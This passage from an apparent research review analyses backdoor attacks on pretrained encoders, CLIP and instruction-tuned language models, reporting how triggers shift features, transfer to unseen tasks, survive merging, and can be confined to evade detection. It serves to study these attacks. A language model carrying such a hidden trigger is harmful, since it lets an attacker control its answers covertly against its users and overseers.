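The wider results, for four models and the two triggers "Trump" and "Bolshevik", support the same conclusion. When the backdoor's target label was Sports, the trigger pushed inputs towards Athlete in all eight combinations of model and trigger. When the target was World, it pushed them towards Office Holder in every combination except T5 with "Bolshevik", where almost everything went to Village. The trigger word's meaning can't explain the push towards Office Holder, since the same word led to Athlete when the target was Sports. The consistency also suggests that random starting weights had little influence, and that much of the displacement lay along directions the clean entries used.

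Similarity does not explain every case. With the trigger "Bolshevik" and the target Business, BART labelled 99.99% of triggered entries as Plant, compared with 6.60% of clean entries. The target Sci/Tech had no stable counterpart. With this target, BERT and T5 labelled triggered entries as Animal, but GPT-2 labelled 99.73% of them as Written Work when the trigger was "Bolshevik" and split them mainly between Written Work, Company and Album when it was "Trump".

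The clean margins may help to explain where the trigger pushed entries towards Animal. BERT's and T5's heads overused that label, giving it to between 12% and 18% of clean entries when the correct share was 7.1%, while GPT-2's heads gave it to just under 8%. Many other entries in BERT and T5 were therefore probably close to being labelled Animal. Overuse can't be the whole explanation, though, because the BERT head that sent Sports to Athlete also overused Animal.

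Backdoors with sentiment targets are a harder test because no DBPedia category obviously corresponds to Positive or Negative. The new labels were still far from random. When the target was Positive, BERT sent most triggered entries to Album for all three trigger words, and GPT-2 did so for two of the three. When the target was Negative, GPT-2 sent most triggered entries to Animal for all three words. The target label evidently affects the direction of the displacement even when the trigger word changes.

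On grammar judgements, BERT's "Trump" backdoors sent most sentences to Acceptable when the original target was Positive and to Unacceptable when it was Negative. The new label again seems to be the one more similar to the target, although with only two labels this could easily happen by chance. On the dataset with gender labels, both backdoors mainly produced Female, so different targets can also lead to the same new label.

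The similarity and geometry explanations can both be true. Backdoor training produces a displacement that raises the target's score under the old head. If the target is Sports, this displacement probably moves a triggered text towards the features of sports news. A new head that recognises athletes partly by those features will then raise the score of Athlete. If no new label clearly shares the target's features, some label still has the largest $w_k \cdot d$, and the result can look arbitrary.

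One could test this by giving clean AG News articles to the DBPedia head. If the head also classified clean technology articles as Animal, even that odd result would reflect a similarity between the two labels' features, though not one evident from their names.

### Plots of the feature vectors

Zhang and colleagues also plotted clean and triggered texts from three new tasks, using BERT with an AG News backdoor and the trigger "Trump". They used t-SNE, which draws long vectors as points on a plane and is designed to keep close neighbours together. Clean and triggered texts formed clearly separated clusters.

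The plots support the idea that the trigger has a large effect on the model's internal representation of a text. They don't show whether the trigger shifts the representation or replaces it, because both would produce separate clusters. t-SNE doesn't preserve directions, and the distance between two clusters in a plot is a poor guide to the distance between the original vectors. A BERT without a backdoor might also separate texts that begin with "Trump" from texts that don't, and the plots don't include that comparison.

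A more direct check would be to calculate the displacement for each text. If the displacements have similar lengths and directions, a single $d$ is a good approximation.

### Orthogonality and linearity

More evidence comes from a different group, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Orthogonality and Linearity of Backdoor Attacks*. They observed that networks learn a backdoor within about ten passes through the training data, and the ordinary task more slowly. They therefore treat training as two stages. If $\theta_b$ are the weights after the first stage and $\theta_c$ the weights after the second, the response to a triggered input $x_b$ is approximately

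$$f(x_b, \theta_c) \approx f(x_b, \theta_b) + \nabla_\theta f(x_b, \theta_b) \cdot (\theta_c - \theta_b).$$

The gradient $\nabla_\theta f$ describes how the output changes as the weights change. If the later weight changes are at right angles to it, the last term is zero and the backdoor doesn't change. They call this property orthogonality. In one experiment, they trained a network on poisoned CIFAR-10 pictures for ten passes and then on clean ones for 100, and the attack success rate was still 100%. The clean pictures had the same ten labels, so this doesn't contradict Guo and colleagues' finding that backdoors fade as a network learns new classes.

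To measure orthogonality, they calculated the angle between the average training gradients for clean and triggered pictures. To measure linearity, they selected the neurons that responded most to the trigger, added random noise to the input of this part of the network, and tested how well a linear formula predicted the resulting changes at each layer. The linearity score is the share of variation that the formula explains, so a score of 1 is a perfect fit.

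| Attack | Trigger | Linearity | Angle |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | small patch | 0.99 | 79° |
| Blend | second image mixed in | 1.00 | 73° |
| WaNet | slight warping of the picture | 0.82 | 65° |
| Instagram | photo filter | 0.82 | 62° |
| Composite | combination of ordinary features | 0.68 | 43° |
| None (clean network) | none | 0.47 | 42° |

Seven of the 13 attacks in their full results had linearity scores of at least 0.99, and the other six ranged from 0.68 to 0.88. They also use "orthogonal" loosely, applying it to angles of about 70°, where two gradients still have a cosine similarity of 0.34.

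A high linearity score is relevant to the displacement because a linear function turns a constant change in its input into a constant change in its output. For a matrix $A$ and a change $\delta$, $A(u + \delta) - Au = A\delta$ for every $u$. So if a patch changes the early layers' activations in the same way for every picture, and the later layers respond linearly, the displacement of the feature vector is also the same for every picture.

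*Training with More Confidence* (2022) suggests why deep networks might behave this way. In the two image networks it tested, triggered pictures produced much higher activations than clean ones across successive layers. Many networks use neurons that output zero for negative inputs and pass positive inputs on unchanged, so a strong positive signal keeps these neurons in their linear range. According to *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* (2025), the 2024 paper claims that a near-perfectly poisoned network implements its backdoor through an affine map, which is a linear function plus a constant.

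This evidence is indirect because neither score measures the displacement itself. The noise test covers only neurons chosen for their response to the trigger, and small changes can have linear effects that still differ from picture to picture. BadNets and Blend have almost perfect linearity scores, yet Ahlers and colleagues' correction at the last depth only partly restored accuracy for both attack types. The two studies used slightly different networks, but a high linearity score evidently doesn't guarantee a constant displacement in the features a new head receives.

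The displacement can also vary from picture to picture at one depth and be nearly constant at another. Input-aware attacks use a different trigger for each picture. On CIFAR-10, subtracting the average displacement restored only 2.66% accuracy at the first depth but 88.13% at the last, compared with a clean accuracy of 91.28%. By the last depth, the network had apparently turned many different triggers into much the same change in its features.

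The constant-shift model probably fits worst when the trigger consists of ordinary features or works only on some classes. Composite attacks use ordinary features as triggers, and their 43° angle is almost the same as a clean network's. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues also trained backdoors that affect only one original class. One patch trigger succeeded on 96.33% of pictures from that class and 1.32% of pictures from other classes. They call this "conditional linearity", because the network responds linearly for the chosen class but not for the rest. The angles for these attacks fell to between 47° and 53°, although the linearity scores remained between 0.82 and 0.99.

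These attacks don't require the displacement to vary with the input. A constant displacement could lower the chosen class's score and raise the target's enough for the target to score highest on pictures from that class, but not on pictures from other classes. If the displacement does vary, $d$ in the derivation becomes $d(x)$, and inputs from different original classes may go to different new labels. Zhang and colleagues' text experiments don't test this, because each used one fixed trigger word for texts of every class.

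## Can a trigger be made to work on every task, or on only one?

In the experiments described so far, the attacker trained a model to misbehave on one task, and the trigger's effects on later tasks were a by-product. An attacker can instead target the later tasks by training the encoder to produce particular features when the trigger is present. Researchers have studied such backdoors since 2019. Zhang and colleagues instead tried to build a backdoor that affects only its own task.

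### A trigger for a class the model lacks

Yao, Li and colleagues (2019) introduced latent backdoors in *Regula Sub-rosa*. In one of their examples, a face-recognition model has no label for Elon Musk. The attacker trains it so that any face with a certain tattoo produces nearly the same features, at an inner layer, as a photograph of Musk. The model can't yet identify anyone as Musk, so the tattoo doesn't work as a trigger. If Tesla later reuses the model to recognize its own staff, it will add Musk as a label and train on his photographs. The new layers then learn to connect those features with his name, and the model starts to identify people with the tattoo as Musk.

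The attack relies on the layers that the user leaves frozen. Let $h$ stand for those layers and $r$ for the later layers that the user trains. If $x'$ is an input with the trigger and $z$ is a clean example of the target class, then

$$h(x') \approx h(z) \quad\Rightarrow\quad r(h(x')) \approx r(h(z)).$$

This holds for any well-behaved $r$, so the attacker doesn't need to know how the user will train $r$. A triggered input should get the target label about as often as real examples of the target class do. The argument no longer applies if the user also retrains $h$. Yao and colleagues tried four defences, and only retraining more layers disrupted the backdoor, though it could reduce accuracy on clean inputs.

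They tested the attack on four tasks, first with up to 50 images of the target class and then with only one.

| New task | Labels | Attack success | Success with one target image | Clean accuracy | Clean accuracy without backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits 5–9 | 5 | 96.6% | 46.6% | 97.3% | 96.0% |
| US traffic signs | 17 | 100% | 70.1% | 85.6% | 84.7% |
| Faces | 65 | 100% | 92.4% | 91.8% | 97.4% |
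| Irises | 520 | 100% | 78.6% | 90.8% | 90.4% |

The iris result is the most surprising because the original model recognised faces, but the attacker had to guess that someone would reuse the model for irises and had to collect iris images in advance. Yao and colleagues describe accuracy on clean inputs as comparable to that of ordinary models. This is fair for three tasks, but the face classifier lost 5.6 percentage points.

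In Zhang and colleagues' text classifiers, a backdoor for Sports made a new head predict Athlete, seemingly by accident. Latent backdoors create this kind of effect deliberately.

Yao and colleagues call the backdoor dormant while the target class is missing, but that may be too strong. If a company's staff don't include Musk, a face with the tattoo still produces features like his, and the classification head must still assign it to an employee, possibly the one who looks most like him. The attack success rate would be undefined, but the trigger could still change the output substantially.

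### A trigger that disrupts every task

A latent backdoor is useful to the attacker only if the later task includes the class the attacker targeted. Shen, Ji and colleagues (2021), in *Backdoor Pre-trained Models Can Transfer to All*, removed this condition by training language models to turn any text containing the trigger into a fixed feature vector $v$, chosen in advance. In one example, the sentence "I love the book Harry Potter" gets ordinary features and the label Positive. Replacing "Harry Potter" with the trigger "Don Quixote" changes every number in the feature vector to 1 and the label to Negative.

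This is a deliberately built version of the replacement model from the previous section. If $v$ completely replaces the text's representation, a linear head gives every triggered text the same label, the one with the highest $w_k \cdot v + b_k$.

The attacker chooses $v$, but the user's training determines $w_k$ and $b_k$. Shen and colleagues point out that different datasets, random starting weights and training runs produce different heads, so the attacker can't find out which label the trigger gives until the classifier is trained. An arbitrary vector such as all ones is probably unlike the features of any clean text, so small differences between training runs may decide the label.

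An attacker who wants a particular label can plant several triggers with different vectors, hoping that one produces it. Shen and colleagues compared two ways of choosing the vectors and measured the share of labels that at least one trigger produced, averaged over ten repetitions. The table also gives the share expected if each trigger led to a random label, which is $1-(1-1/m)^n$ for $n$ triggers and $m$ labels.

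| Dataset | Labels | Nine triggers, first method | Expected by chance | Eight triggers, second method | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 4 | 75% | 92% | 95% | 90% |
| Subjects | 4 | 77.5% | 92% | 90% | 90% |
| YouTube | 9 | 45.6% | 65% | 67.8% | 61% |

The second method did about as well as chance and the first did worse. An attacker with many triggers has more chances that one will behave as intended, but little control over how any particular trigger behaves.

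The replacement was also incomplete. In a test of six triggers, a single insertion at the start of the text succeeded 78.3% of the time on average, with a range from 59.8% to 98.7%. Shen and colleagues also counted how many times they had to insert a trigger to change the answer. The average was 1.0 for short film-review sentences, 1.5 for full IMDb reviews and 5.0 for emails from the Enron spam dataset, although the emails are only slightly longer than the reviews. If the trigger always produced exactly $v$, one insertion would be enough everywhere, so some of the original text evidently still reached the head.

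Chen, Meng and colleagues (2021), in *BadPre*, trained BERT to produce wrong features when a trigger was present, without specifying which vector it should produce, and then adapted it to ten language tasks. On clean inputs, most scores fell by less than 1% compared with an ordinary BERT, though one fell by 7.7%. With the trigger, the losses ranged from about 20% to 100%. Accuracy fell from 92.2% to 51.3% on film-review sentences, and from 83.9% to 33.0% on a three-label task about whether one sentence follows from another.

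These scores are close to what a classifier would get by guessing, or by giving every input the same label. Two other results suggest that the model at least sometimes gave every input the same label. On a task that asks whether two sentences are paraphrases, the F1 score fell to exactly zero, which means the model identified no paraphrases correctly, but it still classified 31.6% of all pairs correctly. A model that always answered "not a paraphrase" would produce this result. On grammar judgements, the Matthews correlation, which is 1 for perfect answers and 0 for answers unrelated to the truth, also fell to exactly zero. A model that always gives the same answer scores zero, and random guessing also scores zero on average, so this result is not worse than random guessing, although Chen and colleagues interpret it that way.

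On a sentence-similarity task, however, the trigger lowered the correlation with human ratings from 0.88 to between 0.60 and 0.64, so the features still contained a good deal of information about the sentences. The grammar result should also be compared with the clean control that Chen and colleagues ran. Inserting one of their triggers, which were meaningless strings such as "cf", lowered the correlation on the grammar task from 0.54 to 0.32 even for a BERT with no backdoor, presumably because the string makes a sentence less grammatical.

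### A recent test on speech models

*Backdooring Acoustic Foundation Models for Physically Realizable Triggers* (Yun, Ronen and Sharif, 2026) reports the most recent measurements, which come from speech. Yun and colleagues planted backdoors in HuBERT and WavLM, two encoders that turn recordings into features. The trigger was an everyday sound, usually a siren, played at any point in the recording. Like Shen and colleagues, they aimed to replace the features with a fixed vector. They likewise conclude that an attacker can't define one target label in advance for every later task, so they tried only to make the models fail.

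They tested nine tasks, including recognising speech, speakers, intentions and emotions, and report a large drop in performance on all of them. For speech recognition they used the word error rate, which counts wrong, missing and extra words as a share of the words spoken. The siren raised it from 11.4% to 98.4% in the backdoored model but only from 11.4% to 14.4% in a clean one, so almost all of the effect was due to the backdoor. When they adapted Shen and colleagues' method to speech recognition, the error rate with the trigger was only 59.4%, and accuracy on clean speech suffered too. That method works for text but evidently doesn't transfer to speech unchanged.

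The backdoor was somewhat weaker when the speech and the siren came from two loudspeakers in a room. The backdoored model's error rate was 82.7%, compared with 24.8% for a clean model under the same conditions.

As in the studies of continued training, Yun and colleagues found that the backdoor survived ordinary adaptation but that extensive retraining of the whole model could weaken it. They consider this defence burdensome because each user has to repeat it for each task. These results are recent, but they provide little evidence about very large models because both encoders have 95 million parameters, fewer than BERT.

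### A trigger confined to one task

A backdoor with side effects on every task may be noticed, so Zhang and colleagues tried to make the trigger "Trump" work on film reviews without changing answers on other tasks. They trained the encoder on the backdoor task and on four others in which the trigger did not change the correct answer. They then froze the encoder and trained new heads for ten tasks it had not been trained on.

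The backdoor still had attack success rates between 99.5% and 100% on film reviews in BERT, BART, GPT-2 and T5. GPT-2 lost up to 4.4 points of clean accuracy compared with an ordinary backdoored version, and the other models lost less than one point.

Without confinement, most of the 80 output shifts on the ten tasks were above 0.5. With confinement, none were above 0.5, and 72 were below 0.1. For example, when T5 had the target Negative, the shift on sorting products fell from 1.83 to 0.0009.

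A shift below 0.1 can still be noticeable. On a task with two equally common labels, a shift of 0.1 means the trigger moves the split from 50–50 to about 72–28. More than half of the confined shifts were below 0.01, which would move an even split to about 57–43 at most. The largest was 0.44, for GPT-2 on tweets about suicide. If clean tweets split evenly, about 93% of triggered tweets got the same label.

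Zhang and colleagues repeated the experiment with the larger OPT and TinyLlama models. Eight of ten shifts were below 0.1 in OPT and seven of ten in TinyLlama. Confinement reduced TinyLlama's shift on hate speech only from 0.30 to 0.26.

It was also less complete when the backdoor task was sorting AG News articles by topic. Of 160 shifts, 116 were below 0.1 and six were still above 0.5. The models differed a lot, with 38 of BART's 40 shifts below 0.1 but only 20 of T5's. The shift grew in six cases. For example, for T5 with the target World, the shift on disaster tweets rose from 0.15 to 0.41.

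The news results also suggest that confinement works best on tasks similar to the extra training tasks, although the method doesn't require the attacker to know the later task. The four extra tasks included IMDb film reviews. SST2, one of the ten test tasks, also consists of film reviews with the labels Positive and Negative, and all 16 of its shifts fell from between 0.39 and 0.98 to about 0.02 or less. Only half the shifts were below 0.1 on disaster tweets and environmental claims, which have no similarly close match among the extra tasks.

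### When the new task is closely related

An attacker with a news-topic backdoor would want it to keep working on other news. To test whether it would, Zhang and colleagues trained new heads for the confined AG News encoders on BBC articles from categories that resemble those of AG News. These are the attack success rates for three of the target labels.

| Model | Sci/Tech | Business | Sports |
|---|---|---|---|
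| BERT | 89.69% | 72.50% | 76.56% |
| BART | 94.69% | 68.44% | 30.94% |
| GPT-2 | 66.56% | 47.81% | 41.88% |
| T5 | 94.38% | 70.31% | 83.13% |

The four categories had equal numbers of articles, so a harmless classifier would score about 25% if every article is counted. BART's Sports backdoor scored barely above that. At the other extreme, Zhang and colleagues measured 96% for GPT-2 in the move from IMDb to SST2 described earlier.

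They conclude that the backdoor survives on related tasks, but this is too generous because the results range from 31% to 96%. Part of the loss may come from the change of dataset. A comparison with unconfined encoders on the same BBC articles would show how much of it comes from confinement. The attacker's two aims may also conflict, since training the encoder to ignore the trigger in other kinds of text could make it ignore the trigger in news from a different source.

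BART had some of the smallest shifts on unrelated tasks and the lowest success rate on BBC articles. GPT-2 also had low success rates on BBC articles in all three columns, but its trigger was less confined to the target task, so the models don't show a simple trade-off between confinement and success on BBC articles.

### How an encoder can confine a trigger

The encoder receives only text, with no information about which head will use its features, so it can't switch the backdoor off when someone attaches a new head. A trigger could still be confined to one task in two ways.

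The encoder might produce a large displacement only when the rest of the text resembles text from the backdoor task. "Trump" would then change the features of a film review but have little effect on those of a product description. In the notation of the previous section, the displacement would be $d(x)$, large for some texts and close to zero for others.

Alternatively, the trigger might shift every text's representation by the same $d$, but in a direction that affects only sentiment predictions. It would then have little effect on the predictions of a new head with weights $w_k$ if $w_k \cdot d$ were nearly equal for all labels $k$, because adding the same amount to every score doesn't change which is highest.

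The BBC results favour the first explanation. BART's new head classified 97.5% of clean BBC articles correctly in the Sports case, so it could recognise sports news from the encoder's features. If "Trump" had moved BBC articles towards those features as strongly as it moved AG News articles, the head would probably have labelled far more than 31% of them Sport. The trigger therefore seems to have moved BBC articles less, or differently.

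This is indirect evidence about one model, and the two mechanisms could operate together. A simple test would be to give a confined sentiment encoder tweets and product descriptions that contain the trigger, and classify them with the original sentiment head. Nearly all should get the target label if the displacement is constant, but many should keep their normal labels if it depends on the text.

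Encoders can learn to respond to a trigger only under certain conditions. Yun and colleagues trained a HuBERT model to respond to a beep followed by a bark. Its word error rate was 81.9% with the sounds in that order, 12.5% with the order reversed, and below 15% with either sound alone. Just as their trigger depended on a second sound, a trigger confined to one task could depend on the kind of text around it.

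Under either explanation, cross-task effects are common in ordinary backdoored encoders but not inevitable. Backdoor training on one dataset doesn't train the model to limit its response to the trigger to one task, because every triggered example belongs to the same task. Extra training can add that limit.

A small output shift therefore doesn't prove that a model is safe. Someone who knew the trigger and tested a confined BART sentiment encoder on all ten tasks would find almost no effect, even though the trigger controls nearly every answer on film reviews. A user who doesn't know the trigger would find the backdoor even harder to detect.

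### Merging a backdoored model with clean ones

Users also combine models by adding up changes to their weights. If $\theta_0$ are the weights of a shared starting model and $\theta_A$ the weights after someone has trained it on task A, the difference $\tau_A = \theta_A - \theta_0$ is called a task vector. A user can add the new skill to the starting model with

$$\theta = \theta_0 + \lambda \tau_A,$$

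where $\lambda$ sets the strength, and can add further task vectors for other skills.

*BadTV* (2025) tests attacks in which the attacker supplies one of these vectors and the rest of the model is clean. When the vector taught CLIP to read handwritten digits, four of six types of backdoor succeeded more than 99.8% of the time in the merged model. The other two, both clean-label attacks, succeeded 88.6% and 49.1% of the time. Clean accuracy was at least 98.5% in every case, so the merged model looked normal.

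This is partly expected, because with a single task vector and $\lambda = 1$, the formula gives $\theta = \theta_A$, the attacker's own model. Using a smaller $\lambda$ or several vectors could dilute or disturb the backdoor. *BadTV* reports that attack success remained high in more complex combinations, and that reducing $\lambda$ might weaken the backdoor but also weakens the skill the user wanted.

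The attack was designed for merging, so its results don't show how often an ordinary backdoor survives merging. Users sometimes subtract a task vector to make a model forget a skill. *BadTV* found that a single backdoor works after the vector is added or after it is subtracted, but not both. Its attack combines two backdoors to cover both cases.

Attack success on the digit task also does not measure how the trigger affects tasks whose vectors were clean. All tasks in a merged model share one image encoder, so a backdoor from the digit vector could change how the model classifies cars or street scenes. Testing this would require comparing the model's answers on those tasks with and without the trigger, then repeating the comparison on a model merged only from clean vectors.

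## What happens when the labels are given as words instead of a new head?

A new head learns its weights from the user's data, so an attacker can't be sure in advance which label a trigger will favour. Some models need no new head. The user writes the labels as words, and the model processes them with weights it already had when the attacker planted the backdoor. CLIP works this way for images, as do instruction-following language models for text.

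### How CLIP turns words into labels

CLIP gives an image the label whose caption is nearest to it in the feature space shared by its image and text encoders. It learned this space from 400 million image-text pairs from the internet, according to *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*. Training increased each image's similarity to its own caption and reduced its similarity to other captions.

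This suggests what an image trigger should do under new labels. Let $\hat u_k$ be the text vector for label $k$, scaled to length one, and let $t$ be the attacker's target. If the trigger makes every picture's vector point in the same direction as $\hat u_t$, the score of label $k$ is

$$s(x', k) \approx \gamma\, \hat u_t^\top \hat u_k .$$

A triggered picture scores highest on the target label if the user's list includes it, and otherwise on the label whose caption is most similar to the target's. If the target is "airplane" and the list contains only "helicopter" and some flowers and furniture, the model would probably label triggered pictures "helicopter". The attacker could check this before releasing the model by trying lists that users are likely to enter.

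This argument is idealised, since a real trigger may move the picture's vector only part of the way. It is also still a prediction, because the main experiments on backdoored CLIP models kept the target among the labels.

### Five backdoored models in different uses

Xiang and colleagues reproduced five published backdoors in the same CLIP model, froze the weights, and used each backdoored model in several ways. Most tests used the ten classes of CIFAR-10, with "airplane" as the target. The table shows how often the target class scored highest in three of these uses.

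| Backdoor | Labels typed as words | New classifier on image features | Image–text retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadEncoder | 0.9998 | 0.9996 | 0.0001 |
| Liang-BadCLIP | 0.9994 | 0.9992 | 0.0001 |
| ContrastivePoisoning | 1.0000 | 1.0000 | 0.0001 |
| Bai-BadCLIP | 0.0973 | 1.0000 | 0.0010 |
| ToxicTextCLIP | 0.0971 | not applicable | 0.0009 |

A value near 0.10 in the first column means the trigger had no effect. One in ten CIFAR-10 test pictures shows an airplane, so an accurate model unaffected by the trigger gives that label about 10% of the time.

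The first three backdoors succeeded almost every time, both with typed labels and with a classifier that the user trained on the image features. Both tests used the same ten classes, so the second involved a new head but no new labels, which is the mildest kind of reuse.

The same three backdoors almost never succeeded in image–text retrieval, where a system searches a collection for the best match to a query. Xiang and colleagues conclude that an attack's success on its own task is a poor guide to the risk in other uses. Their explanation for the difference is that these backdoors work through CLIP's image encoder and weaken when a system bypasses it.

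That explanation seems incomplete, because retrieval and classification with typed labels both use the same image–text score. They differ in what competes. For a triggered picture $x'$ to get the target label, the target caption $t$ has to beat the other captions for that picture:

$$s(x', t) > s(x', t_j) \quad \text{for every other label } j.$$

For the picture to come first when someone searches for the target caption, it has to beat the other pictures:

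$$s(x', t) > s(z, t) \quad \text{for every other picture } z.$$

A triggered picture of a frog could match "airplane" better than it matches the nine other labels, and still match it less well than hundreds of real airplane pictures do. Xiang and colleagues list several measures for the retrieval test but don't make clear which one produced 0.0001, so it's hard to say whether this explains that score. The result shouldn't reassure someone who searches a different image collection or counts the top 100 results.

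### Why "not applicable" is not zero

Xiang and colleagues use "not applicable" when the attacker's target isn't a possible outcome or when the trigger can't enter the system. ToxicTextCLIP gets this mark for the classifier on image features because it works through poisoned captions, and a classifier that reads only images has no outcome corresponding to the attack's text target.

Counting inapplicable tests as zeros would make a model look safer whenever someone added one. The full results cover six uses. BadEncoder has numbers for three of them, averaging 0.67, and the other three are not applicable. Counting those three as zeros would halve the average to 0.33 without any change to the model.

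In a separate search test on COCO, a collection of captioned photographs, the trigger was a nonsense word in the query. Xiang and colleagues report a change of 0.000 for BadEncoder and the other backdoors with image triggers. Those models had never learned to respond to that word, so "not applicable" would have been a better entry.

"Not applicable" doesn't mean harmless either, because Xiang and colleagues measured only whether the attacker's target won, not the output shift.

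### Swapping the encoders

CLIP has separate image and text encoders, so each can be swapped between models to test which one carries a backdoor. Xiang and colleagues tested all four pairings of image and text encoders from a clean model and a backdoored one. They used the clean model's scaling factor $\gamma$ and the same test for every pairing.

| Backdoor | Both encoders clean | Only image encoder backdoored | Only text encoder backdoored | Both backdoored |
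|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadEncoder | 0.0988 | 0.9998 | 0.0988 | 0.9998 |
| Liang-BadCLIP | 0.0992 | 0.9993 | 0.0994 | 0.9994 |
| ContrastivePoisoning | 0.0991 | 0.9999 | 0.0994 | 1.0000 |
| ToxicTextCLIP | 0.0013 | 0.0011 | 0.0011 | 0.0009 |

In BadEncoder, a clean model gives the target label to 9.88% of triggered pictures, about chance for ten classes. Replacing only its image encoder with the backdoored one raises this to 99.98%, while replacing only its text encoder with the attacker's leaves it at 9.88%. The backdoored image encoder is therefore both necessary and sufficient to produce the backdoor.

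To express this as a single number, Xiang and colleagues calculate how much of the full effect the image encoder produces alone:

$$\frac{a_{\text{image}} - a_{\text{clean}}}{a_{\text{both}} - a_{\text{clean}}} = \frac{0.9998 - 0.0988}{0.9998 - 0.0988} = 1 .$$

The same calculation for the text encoder gives 0. They assign a backdoor to one encoder only if that encoder's share exceeds 0.70 and is at least 0.20 above the next largest share. They also require a total effect of at least 0.05, because dividing by a very small total gives meaningless shares. For ToxicTextCLIP, the total effect was 0.0004 in the wrong direction, and each encoder's share came out as 0.5.

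The BadEncoder result isn't very surprising, because the attack targets an encoder's representations directly and seems to have left the text encoder almost untouched. The other two successful attacks are more informative because they train on images and text together, so the backdoor could have ended up in either encoder or depended on both. The image encoder alone reproduced nearly all of it.

The swap replaces an entire image encoder, so it can identify the component the backdoor depends on, but not the layer or feature within it. The result would be the same whether the backdoor depended on one attention head, the last layer or small changes throughout the encoder. Xiang and colleagues say that they are not locating corrupted parameters.

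### Backdoors that involve the text

ToxicTextCLIP illustrates why the part of the data an attack poisons is a poor guide to which part of the model it affects. The attack poisons captions, but Xiang and colleagues found no sign that the text encoder carried a usable backdoor. The reproduced backdoor was also weak on its own task. The target reached the top five search results in only 7.5% of cases, and stronger settings raised this to 21.5%. When they then used triggered text to reorder a list of candidates, the target came first 5 percentage points less often than without the trigger.

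They therefore built a sixth backdoor, BadTextTower, by changing only the text encoder. Its trigger is a nonsense word in a caption or search query. When they added the word to the caption for "automobile", 99.1% of airplane pictures matched that caption best. In the encoder swap, the rate was 99.1% when only the text encoder was backdoored and 0.1% when only the image encoder was, the reverse of the BadEncoder result.

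BadTextTower also worked in searches. In one COCO example, the highest-ranked airplane result for a query about cars was 886th, and adding the trigger moved an airplane result to first place. Over 200 queries, the share with a target in first place rose by 52.5 percentage points. A classifier that used only the image features was almost unaffected, with a target rate of 0.0017.

As a control, Xiang and colleagues trained only the image encoder to produce the same behaviour. The caption test again gave 99.1%, but the gain on the reordering test was 21.5 points instead of 96.5. A text trigger can therefore work through changes to the image encoder, at least in a simple classification test, so the trigger's location in the input doesn't show which encoder carries the backdoor.

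Bai-BadCLIP, the original attack from *BadCLIP* (2023), depends on both a trigger in the picture and a generated prompt. The trigger is a faint noise pattern. A small additional network, rather than a user, produces the prompt separately for each picture, and CLIP's text encoder processes it along with the class name. The attack aims to make the trigger change the image features and, through the prompt, the text features.

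Xiang and colleagues tested the attack with and without its prompt mechanism and its trigger. With both, the model chose the target label every time. It did so 10.0% of the time with only the prompt mechanism, 10.0% with only the trigger and 10.2% with neither. A user who downloads only CLIP's encoders and types ordinary captions would therefore probably not activate this backdoor.

This makes the 1.0000 for Bai-BadCLIP in the earlier table puzzling. Xiang and colleagues interpret it as success when a system reuses the image features, but they give the same score for the attack's original test, which they describe as "downstream classification" with the prompt mechanism in place. If the image features alone were enough for the attack to work, the trigger should have had some effect without the prompt. The 1.0000 is therefore weak evidence that this backdoor still works with an ordinary new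 head.

### Language models that write the label

Developers train instruction-tuned language models on many tasks, each with a written description of what to do. To classify a film review, the model reads the instruction and the review, and then writes "positive" or "negative". Suppose it turns the instruction $I$ and the text $x$ into a feature vector $h(I, x)$. For a label that is a single word $w$ in its vocabulary, the score is

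$$s_w = e_w \cdot h(I, x),$$

where $e_w$ is the model's output vector for that word. A displacement $d$ changes the score by $e_w \cdot d$, much as with a classification head. The difference is that $e_w$ stays the same when the user moves to another task. If the trigger has come to favour "negative", it can favour the same word wherever "negative" is a possible answer. The instruction also affects $h$, however, so the displacement itself may vary between tasks.

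*NOTABLE* (2023) describes an attack that exploits such shared words. It ties triggers to broadly positive words, such as Yes and Good, or broadly negative ones, such as No and Bad, rather than to the label of one task. The attack focuses on two-label tasks because covering more labels would require several triggers with different meanings.

Wan, Wallace and colleagues (2023) say in *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* that they were the first to study whether a backdoor in a large language model spreads to unseen tasks. They trained T5 models on ten datasets, half about sentiment and half about toxic language, and poisoned five of the ten. They linked the trigger, "James Bond", to favourable labels such as positive or non-toxic.

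Wan and colleagues then put "James Bond" into unfavourable texts from 13 datasets that the models hadn't seen in training. Models with 3 billion and 11 billion parameters gave nearly 100% of these texts the favourable label. When the phrase was instead trained as a trigger for "negative", the error rate was 81%. The trigger kept roughly the same meaning in unpoisoned tasks.

The favourable label differed between datasets, so the models seem to have linked "James Bond" to favourable judgements in general, not just to one word. But the new tasks resembled the poisoned ones. Four of the 13 datasets were about sentiment and the other nine about hate speech, insults and similar content, and the attacker had poisoned training data of both kinds.

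A trigger can transfer well to one family of tasks and poorly to a related one. When Wan and colleagues picked 100 poisoned examples at random, the trigger worked on 83.8% of unseen sentiment texts but only 37.7% of unseen toxicity texts. When they selected examples for their expected effect, it worked on 69.2% and 70.7%, respectively.

### Later tests with newer models

Sivapiromrat, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Trigger Poisoning Amplifies Backdoor Vulnerabilities in LLMs*, repeated much of this design with LLaMA 3.2-3B, Gemma 2-2B and Qwen 2.5-3B. They again poisoned five of ten training tasks and tested the models on unseen classification tasks. Three trigger phrases produced the target answer in 88% to 99% of cases, whether a model learned one of them or all three. "Tom Jerry", a phrase they had not used as a trigger, produced it in only 18% to 22% of cases, so most of the effect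 came from the backdoor rather than ordinary mistakes.

It is unclear whether the trigger pushes predictions towards "negative" or "positive". Their sample poisoned review is favourable but labelled "negative", whereas they describe the test as starting from texts with the negative label. The results support Wan and colleagues' finding that a trigger can control unseen tasks, but they don't show whether a trigger for "negative" transfers as well as one for "positive".

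The trigger also worked less often when only part of it was present. In LLaMA, "James Bond" succeeded 86.8% of the time in this part of the study, compared with 42.7% for "James" and 40.8% for "Bond". Training on several similar names made single words more effective, raising the success rate for "James" alone to 70.9%.

Model size alone is probably a poor guide to how far a trigger will spread. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) highlights the finding that larger models seemed easier to poison. Wan and colleagues found this for sentiment and toxicity, where the 3-billion-parameter model made more than twice as many errors as the one with 770 million. But in another of their experiments, which aimed to disrupt every task, the largest model was the most resistant.

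### The same word or the same meaning?

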